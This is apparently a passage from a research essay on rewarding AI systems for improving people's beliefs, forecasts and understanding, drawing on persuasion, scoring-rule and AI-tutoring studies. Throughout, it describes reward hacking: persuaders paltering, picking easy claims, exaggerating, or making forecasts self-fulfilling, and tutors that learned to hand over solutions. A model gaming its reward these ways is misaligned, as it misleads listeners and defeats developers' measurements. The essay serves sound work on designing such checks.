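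Luettgau and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side in one condition, and to support whatever the participant already believed in another. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. This is surprising because in the conspiracy studies, the persuader's instructions determined whether belief rose or fell. One possible explanation is that people researching a topic ask their own questions, which leaves the AI less room to build a case. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, cautions that the results come from one country, one election and short sessions with a handful of models.

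None of these chatbots had been trained on belief accuracy. The results show that an informative AI can move people toward the truth, and they provide a ready-made way to measure this. They don't show how much further people would move if an AI were rewarded for making their beliefs more accurate.

### Who decides which answer is right

In the house-selling game, the researchers wrote the facts themselves, so the labels could not be wrong. Luettgau and colleagues took their true statements from reports by reputable think tanks with differing political leanings. In the experiments on promoting and debunking, participants supplied their own conspiracy theories, and the researchers had a language model with web search rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. It classified 91% as false and 2% as true, with the rest in between. A developer who labeled every conspiracy theory false would be wrong,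 or at least too confident, in nearly one in ten cases.

Labels are least reliable just after an event, when rumors spread fastest. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and another run within days of the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In the first, which analyzed 472 people who held conspiratorial views of the event, a conversation with a debunking AI lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points more than a conversation about cats and dogs did. In the second, which analyzed 1,042 such people, the difference was 7.5 points.

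Almost nothing was known about the gunman in the Trump case. The AI relied less on facts and reasoning than it had with older conspiracy theories, and more on how much was still unknown, trustworthy sources, and questions that invited people to reflect. Those are sensible things to say, but they lower belief whether or not the theory is true. Participants' belief that there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attempt also fell by 7.6 points. The gunman's motive was, and still is, unclear, so it is hard to say what the right answer would have been, yet training with the label "false" would have rewarded the whole drop.

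In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the AI wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. If a model with the same gap in its knowledge had written the labels, training would have rewarded a persuader for denying the murder. The researchers also acknowledge that some unfolding conspiracies may be real.

Developers can leave such claims out until the facts settle, and date every label so that someone reviews it. For claims that no one can settle directly, some researchers would have AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. If developers leave unsettled claims out, the system trains only on settled questions, but people will use it on open ones. Abdulhai and colleagues trained and tested their seller on the same house-selling task, so their result can't show whether accuracy learned on settled facts carries over to questions like the resident's forecast.

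The mix of true and false claims in training needs as much care as the labels. A system can earn almost the full reward by making people more doubtful about everything if nearly every claim is false, or by making them more credulous if every claim is true. An even split, like the one in the British experiments, removes both shortcuts.

For related reasons, the system must not choose the claims. Its reward for a claim can't exceed the listener's starting error, so it would look for people who are confidently wrong about something easy to correct. Persuading the resident that the charge doesn't apply on Sundays might earn a reward of 0.85, while the best possible correction on the traffic forecast would earn 0.20. A system that picked its own claims could also slant the result without saying anything false, by teaching the resident ten true things in favor of the charge and none against it.

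### How a system could game the target, and what the checks cost

Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, loses reward if it makes the scored belief less accurate, but a system can still mislead listeners about related beliefs that aren't scored. For example, if a developer scores only a resident's belief about whether the neighboring city kept its charge, the system can correct that belief but quote only contented shopkeepers, leaving the resident thinking that everyone there likes the charge. To detect this, developers can ask listeners what else they concluded from the conversation and have someone check those conclusions. They can also show listeners the evidence that the system left out and see whether their beliefs change. Each check lengthens the survey, and each new conclusion needs its own label. Many of these conclusions, such as how popular a policy is, are too vague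 to label clearly.

Even when the developer supplies the pool of claims, a system can still steer the conversation toward the easiest one. Having someone else draw the claim at random before the conversation starts prevents this. Developers can then subtract the effect of an ordinary fact sheet on similar listeners, so that the system is rewarded only for what it adds. In the Trump experiment, the AI conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than a chat about pets did, and most of that advantage, 5.6 points, remained when the comparison was a list of 15 sourced facts. Comparing against a fact sheet requires an extra group of listeners for every claim, and a random draw means that many people will discuss a subject they don't care about.

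Damage to unmeasured beliefs is harder to rule out, since a conversation can affect opinions on subjects it never mentions. In Study 1 of the promotion experiments, participants who heard a case for one conspiracy theory came to believe others more strongly too, and debunking had the opposite effect. Luettgau and colleagues found that researching a topic moved people toward progressive views and away from conservative ones, about equally with a chatbot and a search engine. They found this only because they had asked about political opinions as well as true and false statements.

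The obvious check for side effects is to include some questions drawn at random from a large set after the conversation ends, so the system can't anticipate them. But the answers are noisy, and detecting a shift of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale takes hundreds of people. Hidden questions can therefore show that a system has side effects, but they can't fairly set the reward for one conversation. A developer who finds harmful side effects has to change the training and then pay for the whole survey again.

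When labels are wrong, training rewards a system for agreeing with whoever wrote them. A system trained long enough against a fact-checking model can learn where that model errs, much as the prosecutor in the courtroom game learned what its juror would accept. The risk is greater when the persuader and fact-checker come from the same model family and share the same mistakes. Human fact-checkers can relabel a sample without seeing the original labels, concentrating on the conversations that earned the highest rewards, where exploited errors would show up. They also need the option of marking a claim as unresolved. Their time is expensive, however, and the resident's forecast about the charge would be one of the first claims they set aside as unresolved. Each claim set aside shifts the training further toward questions that nobody disputes.

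## Scoring the probabilities people end up with

An accuracy reward needs a correct answer, so developers may set the resident's traffic forecast aside as unresolved. They can still train on it without establishing that 70% is the correct probability. They record the probability the resident ends up with, wait to see whether traffic falls by 10%, and then grade that probability with a proper scoring rule.

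### Calibration and two scoring rules

Calibration describes how well a set of stated probabilities matches what happens, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or uncalibrated. If traffic doesn't fall, the resident's 70% may still have been the right probability.

A scoring rule, by contrast, grades each forecast separately. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is the squared error

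loss = (b − y)²,

where *b* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is *p*. The loss is (1 − b)² with probability *p* and b² otherwise, so

expected loss = p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b² = b² − 2pb + p = (b − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the listener's belief b. The term (b − p)² is zero when b = p and positive otherwise, so only the true probability minimizes the expected loss, which proves that the Brier score is proper.

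The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the listener gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Its expected value is p ln b + (1 − p) ln(1 − b), which rises until b = p and then falls, so it is proper too.

With a true chance of 70%, the two rules give the following results:

| Resident's final belief | Expected Brier loss | Expected Brier reward, starting from 50% | Expected log score |
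|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.040 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0 | −0.765 |
| 95% | 0.273 | −0.023 | −0.935 |
| 100% | 0.300 | −0.050 | minus infinity |

The Brier reward here is the reduction in loss, (b₀ − y)² − (b₁ − y)². A system that moves the resident from 50% to 90% gets an average reward of zero, and one that moves the resident to 100% gets a negative average reward, whereas the absolute-error reward would have been highest at 100%. Under the log score, even 90% is worse on average than 50%, because the penalty grows without limit as a listener becomes sure of something that turns out to be false.

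A single conversation is weak evidence about these averages. When a resident finishes at 70%, the system gains 0.16 if traffic falls by 10% and loses 0.24 if it doesn't. It would take about 80 unrelated forecasts like this one for the average gain of 0.04 to be two standard errors above zero. Having a thousand residents discuss the same charge hardly helps, since all their forecasts depend on the same outcome. If traffic does fall, the system would have scored higher by moving the resident to 95%. The advantage of stopping at 70% appears only across many questions, so developers need a large supply of them and must not repeat any of them so often that the model learns its answer.

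A scoring rule also can't make up for missing evidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes training for AI forecasting agents, separates an information gap from a reporting gap. If a system finds only the studies that favor the charge, and those studies support 80%, 80% is the best estimate it can give. The difference between 80% and 70% is the information gap. Stating 90% instead of 80% would add a reporting gap. A persuasive AI can also lose accuracy if the listener doesn't believe the number it states.

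### Why calibration alone is too weak

Suppose two residents forecast whether each of 100 city projects will succeed, and 60 do. The first gives every project a 60% chance and is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular project. The second is better informed and gives 50 projects a 90% chance, of which 45 succeed, and the other 50 a 30% chance, of which 15 succeed. The second resident is also perfectly calibrated, and can tell promising projects from doubtful ones. The average Brier loss is 0.24 for the first resident and 0.15 for the second.

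The difference comes from the p(1 − p) term. Listeners can't reduce this term without learning more, but it shrinks as better information moves the probabilities the evidence supports toward 0 or 1. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards a system both for informing people and for keeping their confidence in line with the evidence.

A reward for calibration alone would also be easy to game. A system that can correctly identify seven claims as true and three as false could leave the listener at 70% on all ten. The listener would be perfectly calibrated, but the Brier loss would be 0.21 per claim instead of zero.

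### Training a writer on its reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the method of rewarding a model for the probabilities its readers reach in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They wanted to stop language models from stating guesses as facts. They define a model as linguistically calibrated if readers can make calibrated forecasts from its text.

The definition relies on what they call a reader function, f(x, z). It takes a question *x* and a text *z*, and returns the probabilities that a reader of the text would give to each possible answer. A doctor who reads a case report might put 20% on one diagnosis and 80% on another. If the right answer is *y*, the writer's reward is the log score

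reward = ln f(x, z)_y,

which means the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to *y*. A reader who puts 75% on the right answer brings the writer −0.29, and one who puts only 10% on it brings −2.30.

Researchers can't observe what questions real readers later face, so Band and colleagues used surrogate questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with known answers. Another language model turned each question into a request for a paragraph on its subject. The writer saw only the request, and the reader then had to answer the original question using the paragraph.

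The first of two training steps, summary distillation, taught the writer, a small open model called Llama 2 7B, to express doubt. For each of 10,000 requests, Llama wrote eight paragraphs, and the language model Claude summarized them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named the same band, the summary would give that band about 75%. The researchers then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

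The second step was reinforcement learning with the log-score reward. Human readers would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a surrogate reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. One small model listed the possible answers in a paragraph and another gave each a probability. Because these probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%, the writer could have raised its reward by getting the surrogate to put 90% on each of two rival answers. The researchers prevented this by subtracting five times the gap between the total and 100%, a penalty of 4 points in that case.

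They measured the result by expected calibration error. This measure groups forecasts by the probability of the reader's top answer, finds the gap in each group between that probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, so a perfect score is zero.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Correct answers, simulated reader | Calibration error, simulated reader | Correct answers, human readers | Calibration error, human readers |
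|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for factual correctness | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Summary distillation only | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Summary distillation, then log-score reward | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The model rewarded for correctness almost never expressed doubt, so its readers were fully confident and its calibration error equals the share of wrong answers. Much of the improvement over this model comes from stating some uncertainty. The difference between the last two rows is the gain from the log-score reward, which is smaller, and the confidence intervals for human readers overlap slightly.

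The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training, though not completely. On biomedical questions, the simulated reader's calibration error was 0.620 with the model rewarded for correctness and 0.342 with the log-score model. The second figure is still a large error, and both models gave the right answer less than 40% of the time.

Band and colleagues told their human readers to read the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. They chose 15 readers from 117 candidates through two tests, then dropped five whose answers later diverged from Claude's. The readers also saw the correct answer, because they had to mark whether the paragraph's top answer matched it. The results show that careful people can recover the probabilities the text expresses, but not whether ordinary readers would come to hold those probabilities.

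### Later work on the model's own confidence

Most later research has scored the model's confidence rather than the reader's. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to attach a number from 0 to 10 to every sentence they write, and used a logarithmic formula to reward them for how closely the numbers matched a fact-check. They argue that confidence expressed in ordinary prose is hard for software to process. Their confidence reward doesn't penalize a false sentence if the model gives it a low number, which may be acceptable in a tool for catching errors but would be odd in a persuasive AI.

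Scoring rules have become common in training. Rewarding a model only for right answers can worsen its calibration, because a confident error is penalized no more than a cautious one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a remedy called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, which adds a Brier term to the reward for correctness. A survey by Xu and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, reports that adding the Brier score has improved both accuracy and calibration.

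The choice of scoring rule can still matter. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that all strictly proper rules have the same best answer, but that a model trained on a limited number of examples can learn differently depending on the rule. If a forecast turns out wrong, a listener who was 99.9% sure of it has a Brier loss of 0.998, against 0.980 for one who was 99% sure. Their log scores are −6.9 and −4.6, respectively. Training on the log score therefore puts far more pressure on a system to avoid leaving people almost certain of something false, but a few such cases can dominate a round of training.

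### Whether people forecast better with AI help

Trials with human forecasters come closer to the resident's situation. The researchers used existing models, none of which had been trained on the scores of the people they helped. The trials therefore show what a listener-based score would measure, but not what training on it would achieve.

The largest study is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024). In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of flights in operation worldwide. Some consulted a GPT-4 Turbo assistant told to reason like a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record). Others used the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Compared with the control group's, errors were 24% lower with the superforecaster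 assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one, and the difference between the two assistants was not significant. When one question with extreme outliers was excluded, the reductions were 41% and 29%, and the superforecaster assistant was significantly better than the overconfident one.

People evidently did more than copy the assistant's answers. When the biased assistant was asked directly how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, its answer was 471% too high, yet its users did about as well on that question as the control group. But the trial scored errors in predicted quantities, so it can't show whether people's probabilities became better calibrated.

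Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recorded probabilities. They told 192 people that a model was usually but not always right, and had them discuss hard two-answer questions with it. The model was right on 75% of the questions. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A Brier reward might do little to discourage that. Suppose conversations with a model that is right 75% of the time raise a listener's belief in each of its answers from 50% to 80%. The listener is then slightly too trusting, but the expected Brier loss still falls from 0.250 to 0.190. Giving every answer a 75% probability, while ignoring the model's arguments, would result in a loss of 0.188. In this case, deferring to a mostly reliable model earns nearly all of the available reward, even though it leaves people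 no better at noticing the quarter of answers that are wrong.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot on how people used AI help when making forecasts on questions from Polymarket, a betting market. Ming multiplied Brier losses by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Average Brier loss (×100) |
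|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone, average of four | none | 5.5 |

Ming sorted the AI users into these groups afterward, and those who reasoned with the AI also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so the table can't show that back-and-forth reasoning caused the better forecasts. A separate group of 30 used a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. In that group, 30% reasoned with the model, compared with 21% of the other AI users, but people who would otherwise have copied did no better than people without AI. Users also rated the model only about 1 or 2 out of 10. A reward based on immediate forecasting scores would therefore tend to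 favor giving most people a number.

Results from groups are mixed as well. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared prediction markets that forecast whether published studies would replicate. Markets that combined people and AI did best in some fields, and human-only markets did best in others.

### Stated beliefs, held beliefs and rounding

A scoring rule grades the probability a listener reports, which may differ from what the listener believes. A system could exploit this by telling a resident who is asked whether traffic will fall by 10% that well-informed people answer 70%. One check is to offer the resident a choice between two tickets with the same prize, one that pays if traffic falls by 10% and one that pays with a 60% chance. Someone who believes the probability is 70% should choose the first ticket.

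Developers can also pay listeners by the scoring rule, which makes an honest answer the most profitable one. A contest for the best score would undo this, because people who want to finish first have a reason to state more extreme probabilities than they believe. Schoenegger and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing three winners at random from the top ten. Developers face a similar problem if they train many systems and keep the one with the top score on a few dozen forecasts, because that system may have pushed people to extremes and gotten lucky.

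Rounding is mostly harmless. Answering to the nearest ten points adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier loss, compared with the 0.04 at stake in the resident's forecast. Rounding matters much more under the log score when probabilities are near 0% or 100%. A listener who rounds 1% down to zero receives a score of minus infinity if the event happens. For this reason, Band and colleagues didn't use the log score to evaluate readers, and in training they treated any probability below 0.01% as 0.01%, which keeps the score from falling below about −9.2. Simulated listeners may round too. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt telling models not to favor round numbers unnecessarily.

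### Waiting for outcomes and choosing questions

The resident's forecast could take years to score, and it can never be scored if the city drops the plan. Developers in a hurry will prefer questions that resolve within weeks, such as those about asset prices or monthly statistics, but skill at informing people about those may not carry over to informing them about the effects of a new policy.

Using past events avoids the wait for outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* cites a method that shows a model only evidence from before a cutoff date and scores its forecasts against what happened later. This method could also work with a simulated listener that has no knowledge of later events, but human listeners remember what happened.

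Another option is to use a strong forecast as a temporary answer. If a trusted forecaster puts the probability of the traffic cut at 65%, the developer can reward the system for bringing the resident closer to 65%, then correct the reward once the outcome is known. A forecast that is five percentage points off adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier loss. AI systems are now good enough to supply such forecasts on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, although the human forecasts date from 2024. In the tournament described in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), professional forecasters led the best AI team by a margin far too small to be statistically significant.

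Where a betting market exists, its price may be a better temporary answer. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 entries on ForecastBench had done worse on market questions than the market price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. However, few markets cover one city's traffic, and the resident's question is conditional on the city adopting the charge. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the skills AI forecasters have yet to prove. A persuader trained on a forecaster's numbers would also pass that forecaster's mistakes on to everyone it talks to.

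The choice of questions affects the reward even when every outcome is known. The most a system can expect to gain on a question is (b₀ − p)², the squared distance between the listener's starting belief and the true chance. That is 0.04 for the resident and 0.36 for someone who starts at 10%. As with accuracy rewards, a system that could choose its own questions or listeners would pick those with the largest errors, so someone else has to assign both.

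### Listeners who copy the number, and listeners who discount it

The quickest way for the system to earn the reward is to say "70%" and have the resident repeat it. The resident then has a well-supported probability but doesn't know what supports it. Copying also discards anything the listener knows that the system doesn't. Suppose the resident has heard that a main bridge will close next spring, which would lower the right forecast to 40%. Copying 70% then adds 0.09 to the expected loss. Developers can ask about related quantities for which the system gave no number, such as the chance that traffic falls by 20%, which someone who copied will have little basis for estimating. Developers can also score listeners only on questions where those listeners have useful information of their own, but finding such questions takes work.

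If many people copy the same system, they all adopt its errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no detectable transfer of language models' errors to forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting site. But these forecasters were experienced and cared about calibration, and the study had no randomized groups.

The reward can also favor exaggeration when a listener discounts the system's advice. Suppose the resident moves only halfway toward any number the system gives. An honest "70%" takes the resident from 50% to 60%, while a false "90%" takes them to 70%. The false statement earns a higher Brier reward because the rule is proper for the resident's belief, not for the system's statement. People seem to adjust AI advice in different ways. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI told participants only which of two answers was more likely, and how far they moved depended on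 their confidence and on whether the advice agreed with them. A system trained on such people's reactions could learn to exaggerate differently for each type of listener.

Scoring the system's own stated probability as well, as Zhang and colleagues do for each sentence, would penalize the false "90%". But only a check on the claims themselves would catch a system that correctly states 70% and then uses an invented traffic study to persuade a skeptical resident of that figure.

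### Forecasts that change the event

Band and colleagues assume that the model's writing doesn't affect the right answer. This is true of trivia but not of every forecast about a city. Suppose so many voters ask the same AI whether a referendum will approve the congestion charge that its forecast affects turnout. The chance of approval stays at 50% if the AI leaves people believing it is 50%, but rises to 90% if the AI convinces them that approval is 90% likely, because opponents then stay home.

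Listeners are calibrated in both cases, but the expected Brier loss is 0.25 in the first and 0.09 in the second. The system is therefore rewarded more for making the result predictable than for describing an open contest. It could score just as well by convincing everyone that the charge would fail, if supporters then gave up. A proper scoring rule discourages misreporting a fixed probability, but the proof does not cover a probability that the report itself can change.

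Developers can avoid this in training by using events that listeners can't influence, or facts that are already settled but not yet published, such as last month's traffic count. They can also limit how many people hear any one forecast. Neither precaution works for a released product that millions of people consult before the same vote.

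## Testing whether people understand

The resident can score well under a proper scoring rule just by repeating the AI's "70%". A reward for understanding instead requires the resident to explain that number and use the reasons behind it.

### What understanding adds to a correct belief

Philosophers disagree about exactly what understanding is, but *The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) identifies some largely uncontroversial ideas about it. People who understand a subject see how the facts about it connect. They have a working model of it, which lets them make predictions and classify things they haven't met before, and they can usually explain it to someone else. Philosophers still dispute whether these skills are part of understanding or only tend to come with it, but a tester doesn't have to settle that, because a test can only measure the skills.

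For the congestion charge, a test could cover three abilities that go beyond holding the correct belief:

| Ability | Question for the resident | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the reasons | Why would a charge reduce traffic at all? | Driving at busy hours costs more, so some people take the bus or train, travel later or drop the trip. |
| Applying them to a new case | Would the same charge work as well in a city with poor public transport? | Probably not, because fewer drivers have another way to travel, though some could still change their hours. |
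| Saying what would change the conclusion | What could you learn that would lower your forecast? | For example, that employers will pay the charge for most of the people who drive in. |

The second question is a transfer test, a new problem that requires the same understanding as the one taught. A resident who has only memorized "70%" can't work out the answer from that number. The grader has to mark the reason as well as the prediction, because a guess between "better" and "worse" will be right about half the time. Residents can get full marks whether they support or oppose the charge.

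### Normalized learning gain

Researchers usually score learning by comparing tests taken before and after teaching. A plain difference makes people who already know a lot look badly taught, because they have little room to improve. The normalized learning gain divides the improvement by the room available:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before).

A student who rises from 40% to 70% correct has gained 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, which is a normalized gain of 0.5. A rise from 80% to 90% is also a normalized gain of 0.5.

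The normalized gain is too sensitive to small changes near the top of the scale. On a ten-question test, one extra correct answer produces a gain of 0.17 for someone who started with four right and 1.0 for someone who started with nine. A fall from 90% to 80% would count as −1.0, as large as the best possible gain. For this reason, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, use the normalized gain only for improvements when they train AI tutors, and count declines in ordinary points.

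### A tutor that learned to give the answer

Tutoring is the field where developers have gone furthest in training a model on what its listener can do afterward. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, describe a system now known as TutorRL. The tutor was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model played the student. They discussed a math problem for up to 16 turns. The student then tried the same problem several times, with the whole conversation still in view. Judging models also checked whether the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful in other ways. The main part of the reward was

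reward = s − λ × v,

where *s* is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, *v* is 1 if any judge rejected the conversation and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

After training with no penalty, the tutor raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points and gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. Before training, the figures were 11.3 points and 29.3%. The training improved what the reward measured, since a student who can see the answer in the conversation only has to copy it.

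A penalty of 0.75 cut the leaks to 10.6% and the improvement to 25.3 points. But as in the courtroom game, a model can still earn more reward by breaking the rule if the penalty is small. Models trained with low penalties also found ways to almost give away the answer, such as reducing the problem to "2+3=?" and letting the student finish it.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing version, in which a rejected conversation received a reward of −λ however well the student did. With λ at 1, leaks fell from 18.4% under the ordinary penalty of the same size to 5.3%, and the student's improvement fell from 24.7 points to 12.6. It is hard to say how much of the lost improvement was learning, because the test didn't distinguish learning from copying. The researchers acknowledge that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test on new problems, and that no real students took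 part.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues changed the test by building 8,671 pairs of math problems, one for the tutor to teach and one for the student to attempt afterward. In one pair, the taught problem says that *m* is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and asks for m² − 2m + 1. The test problem says that *r* is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and asks for r² − 5r + 10. Knowing that the first answer is 8 doesn't help with the second problem, but a student who noticed that m² − 2m equals 7 in the first can use the same method to find the second answer, 14.

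Before the test, software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", so the student can reread only its own. The student then attempts the new problem 16 times, and the researchers compare its success rate with its rate before any tutoring.

They also added two pass-or-fail checks. A judging model votes three times on each, and the majority decides. The first check requires everything the tutor said to be correct, and fails a tutor who leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. The second fails a tutor who gives away the solution, whether by stating the answer, naming the key method before the student has attempted anything, or leaving the student only arithmetic to do. A hint that gives away the solution still fails if it is phrased as a question. The tutor may demonstrate the idea on a different example.

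The reward for a conversation is then:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both gates passed and the student improved | *e* × (after − before) / (1 − before) |
| Both gates passed and the student did not improve | after − before |
| Either gate failed | −0.2 |

The factor *e* is at most 1 and shrinks when the tutor's messages or private reasoning are long. A concise tutor who takes the student from 40% to 70% earns 0.50 if both gates pass. If either gate fails, the tutor earns a fixed −0.20, even if the student would have reached 100%. Oddly, this means a tutor earns more for handing over the answer than for an honest conversation that leaves the student 30 points worse off, which earns −0.30.

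### What the gates changed

Macina and colleagues removed parts one at a time from their smallest tutor, which has four billion parameters, to find out which ones mattered. They also used a separate scoring model to compare each tutor's replies with those of human teachers at the same points in recorded lessons.

| Version of the tutor | Normalized gain on the new problem | Conversations that handed over the solution | Replies scored above the human teacher's |
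|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without a new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The gains were almost identical with and without the gates, but the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often without them. Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem had removed the advantage of giving away the solution but added no penalty for it. The simulated student improved by about 0.24 whether it worked out the answer or copied it, so training put no pressure on the tutor to stop.

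The 13% in the third row is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's turns were blank, and a blank message can't reveal anything. Each row also comes from a single training run.

The tutor trained with the full method still gave away the solution in 31% of conversations, according to a judge from a different model family than the judge used in training. The largest tutor did so in 9%, the same rate as before training. These percentages depend heavily on the judge and the setup. For example, untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave away 29.3% of solutions in the TutorRL experiments and 93% here.

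Training also changed how the largest tutor taught. Macina and colleagues classified its moves in simulated lessons based on real tutoring transcripts. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4% of its moves, and requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. Explaining fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. The gates account for the two declines. No part of the reward was explicitly about justification, although the tutor was instructed during training to let students choose the method and put ideas into their own words.

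The tutor stopped setting the student independent work entirely after training, because the benefits of such work appear over several problems and every training conversation ended after one. Encouragement was rare before training and stayed rare because it had no effect on the reward.

### Correct answers that do not carry over

A developer might hope that people who reach correct beliefs with an AI's help will also gain understanding. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. They showed people news headlines with images, some real and some fabricated by AI. A chatbot built on GPT-4o searched the web and tried to persuade anyone who had misjudged an item, using instructions adapted from Costello and colleagues' work on conspiracy theories.

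The final sample of 67 people took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with the chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items without help.

Accuracy on the discussed items rose by about 21 percentage points on average, so a reward for accurate beliefs would have been positive in every session. Accuracy on new items after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the drop came from fabricated items that people took for real. Accuracy before any contact with the chatbot in a session also fell, by 6.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

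The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so boredom or fatigue could explain the decline, especially because the new items came last in each session. The decline is better evidence that the conversations taught no lasting skill than that they damaged an existing one. However, 18 of the 67 participants began as skeptics and came to trust the chatbot by week 4, and several of them said it had taught them to spot false information.

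Rani and colleagues also examined which conversational habits were associated with better judgment. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fabricated items during the conversation and better on new ones afterward (a correlation of 0.29). This agrees with the tutoring research, but the researchers tested many habits, and this result barely reached statistical significance.

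An experiment in high-school mathematics provides a stronger comparison because one group worked without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized experiment in which some students practiced with ordinary ChatGPT and others with a version that gave hints and withheld answers. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test where no one could use AI. The group with hints solved 127% more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

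### What recent classroom trials measured

Later trials tested more carefully designed tutors, and their results depend on which test the researchers look at. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, worked with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in British schools. A student who got a question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with an AI tutor in which a human checked each of the AI's messages before sending it.

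| Help received | Correct on retrying the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| AI tutor with human supervision | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the retry, both kinds of tutoring look far better than a hint. On the next topic, their advantage over a hint is much smaller, and a possible 5.5-point difference between the two tutors appears. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so that difference may not be real. Training a system on retry results would have done almost nothing to encourage it.

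*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee and a test about a week after practice. Some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. In the first exercise, this rule raised the share who did so by 28.7 percentage points, but it produced no clear gain on the later test. Among students under the rule, those who also had an AI tutor scored about three points higher on the first exercise's material a week later, a marginally significant difference. They scored no higher on the equivalent material they hadn't practiced.

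People with access to a tutor also may not use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools, in which students with Khan Academy's AI tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in mathematics, about as much as other studies have found for Khan Academy practice without AI. The median student wrote to the tutor on only a third of practice days, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

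All of these trials compared existing tutors, so they don't show what training on human students' delayed test scores would achieve.

### The feeling of understanding

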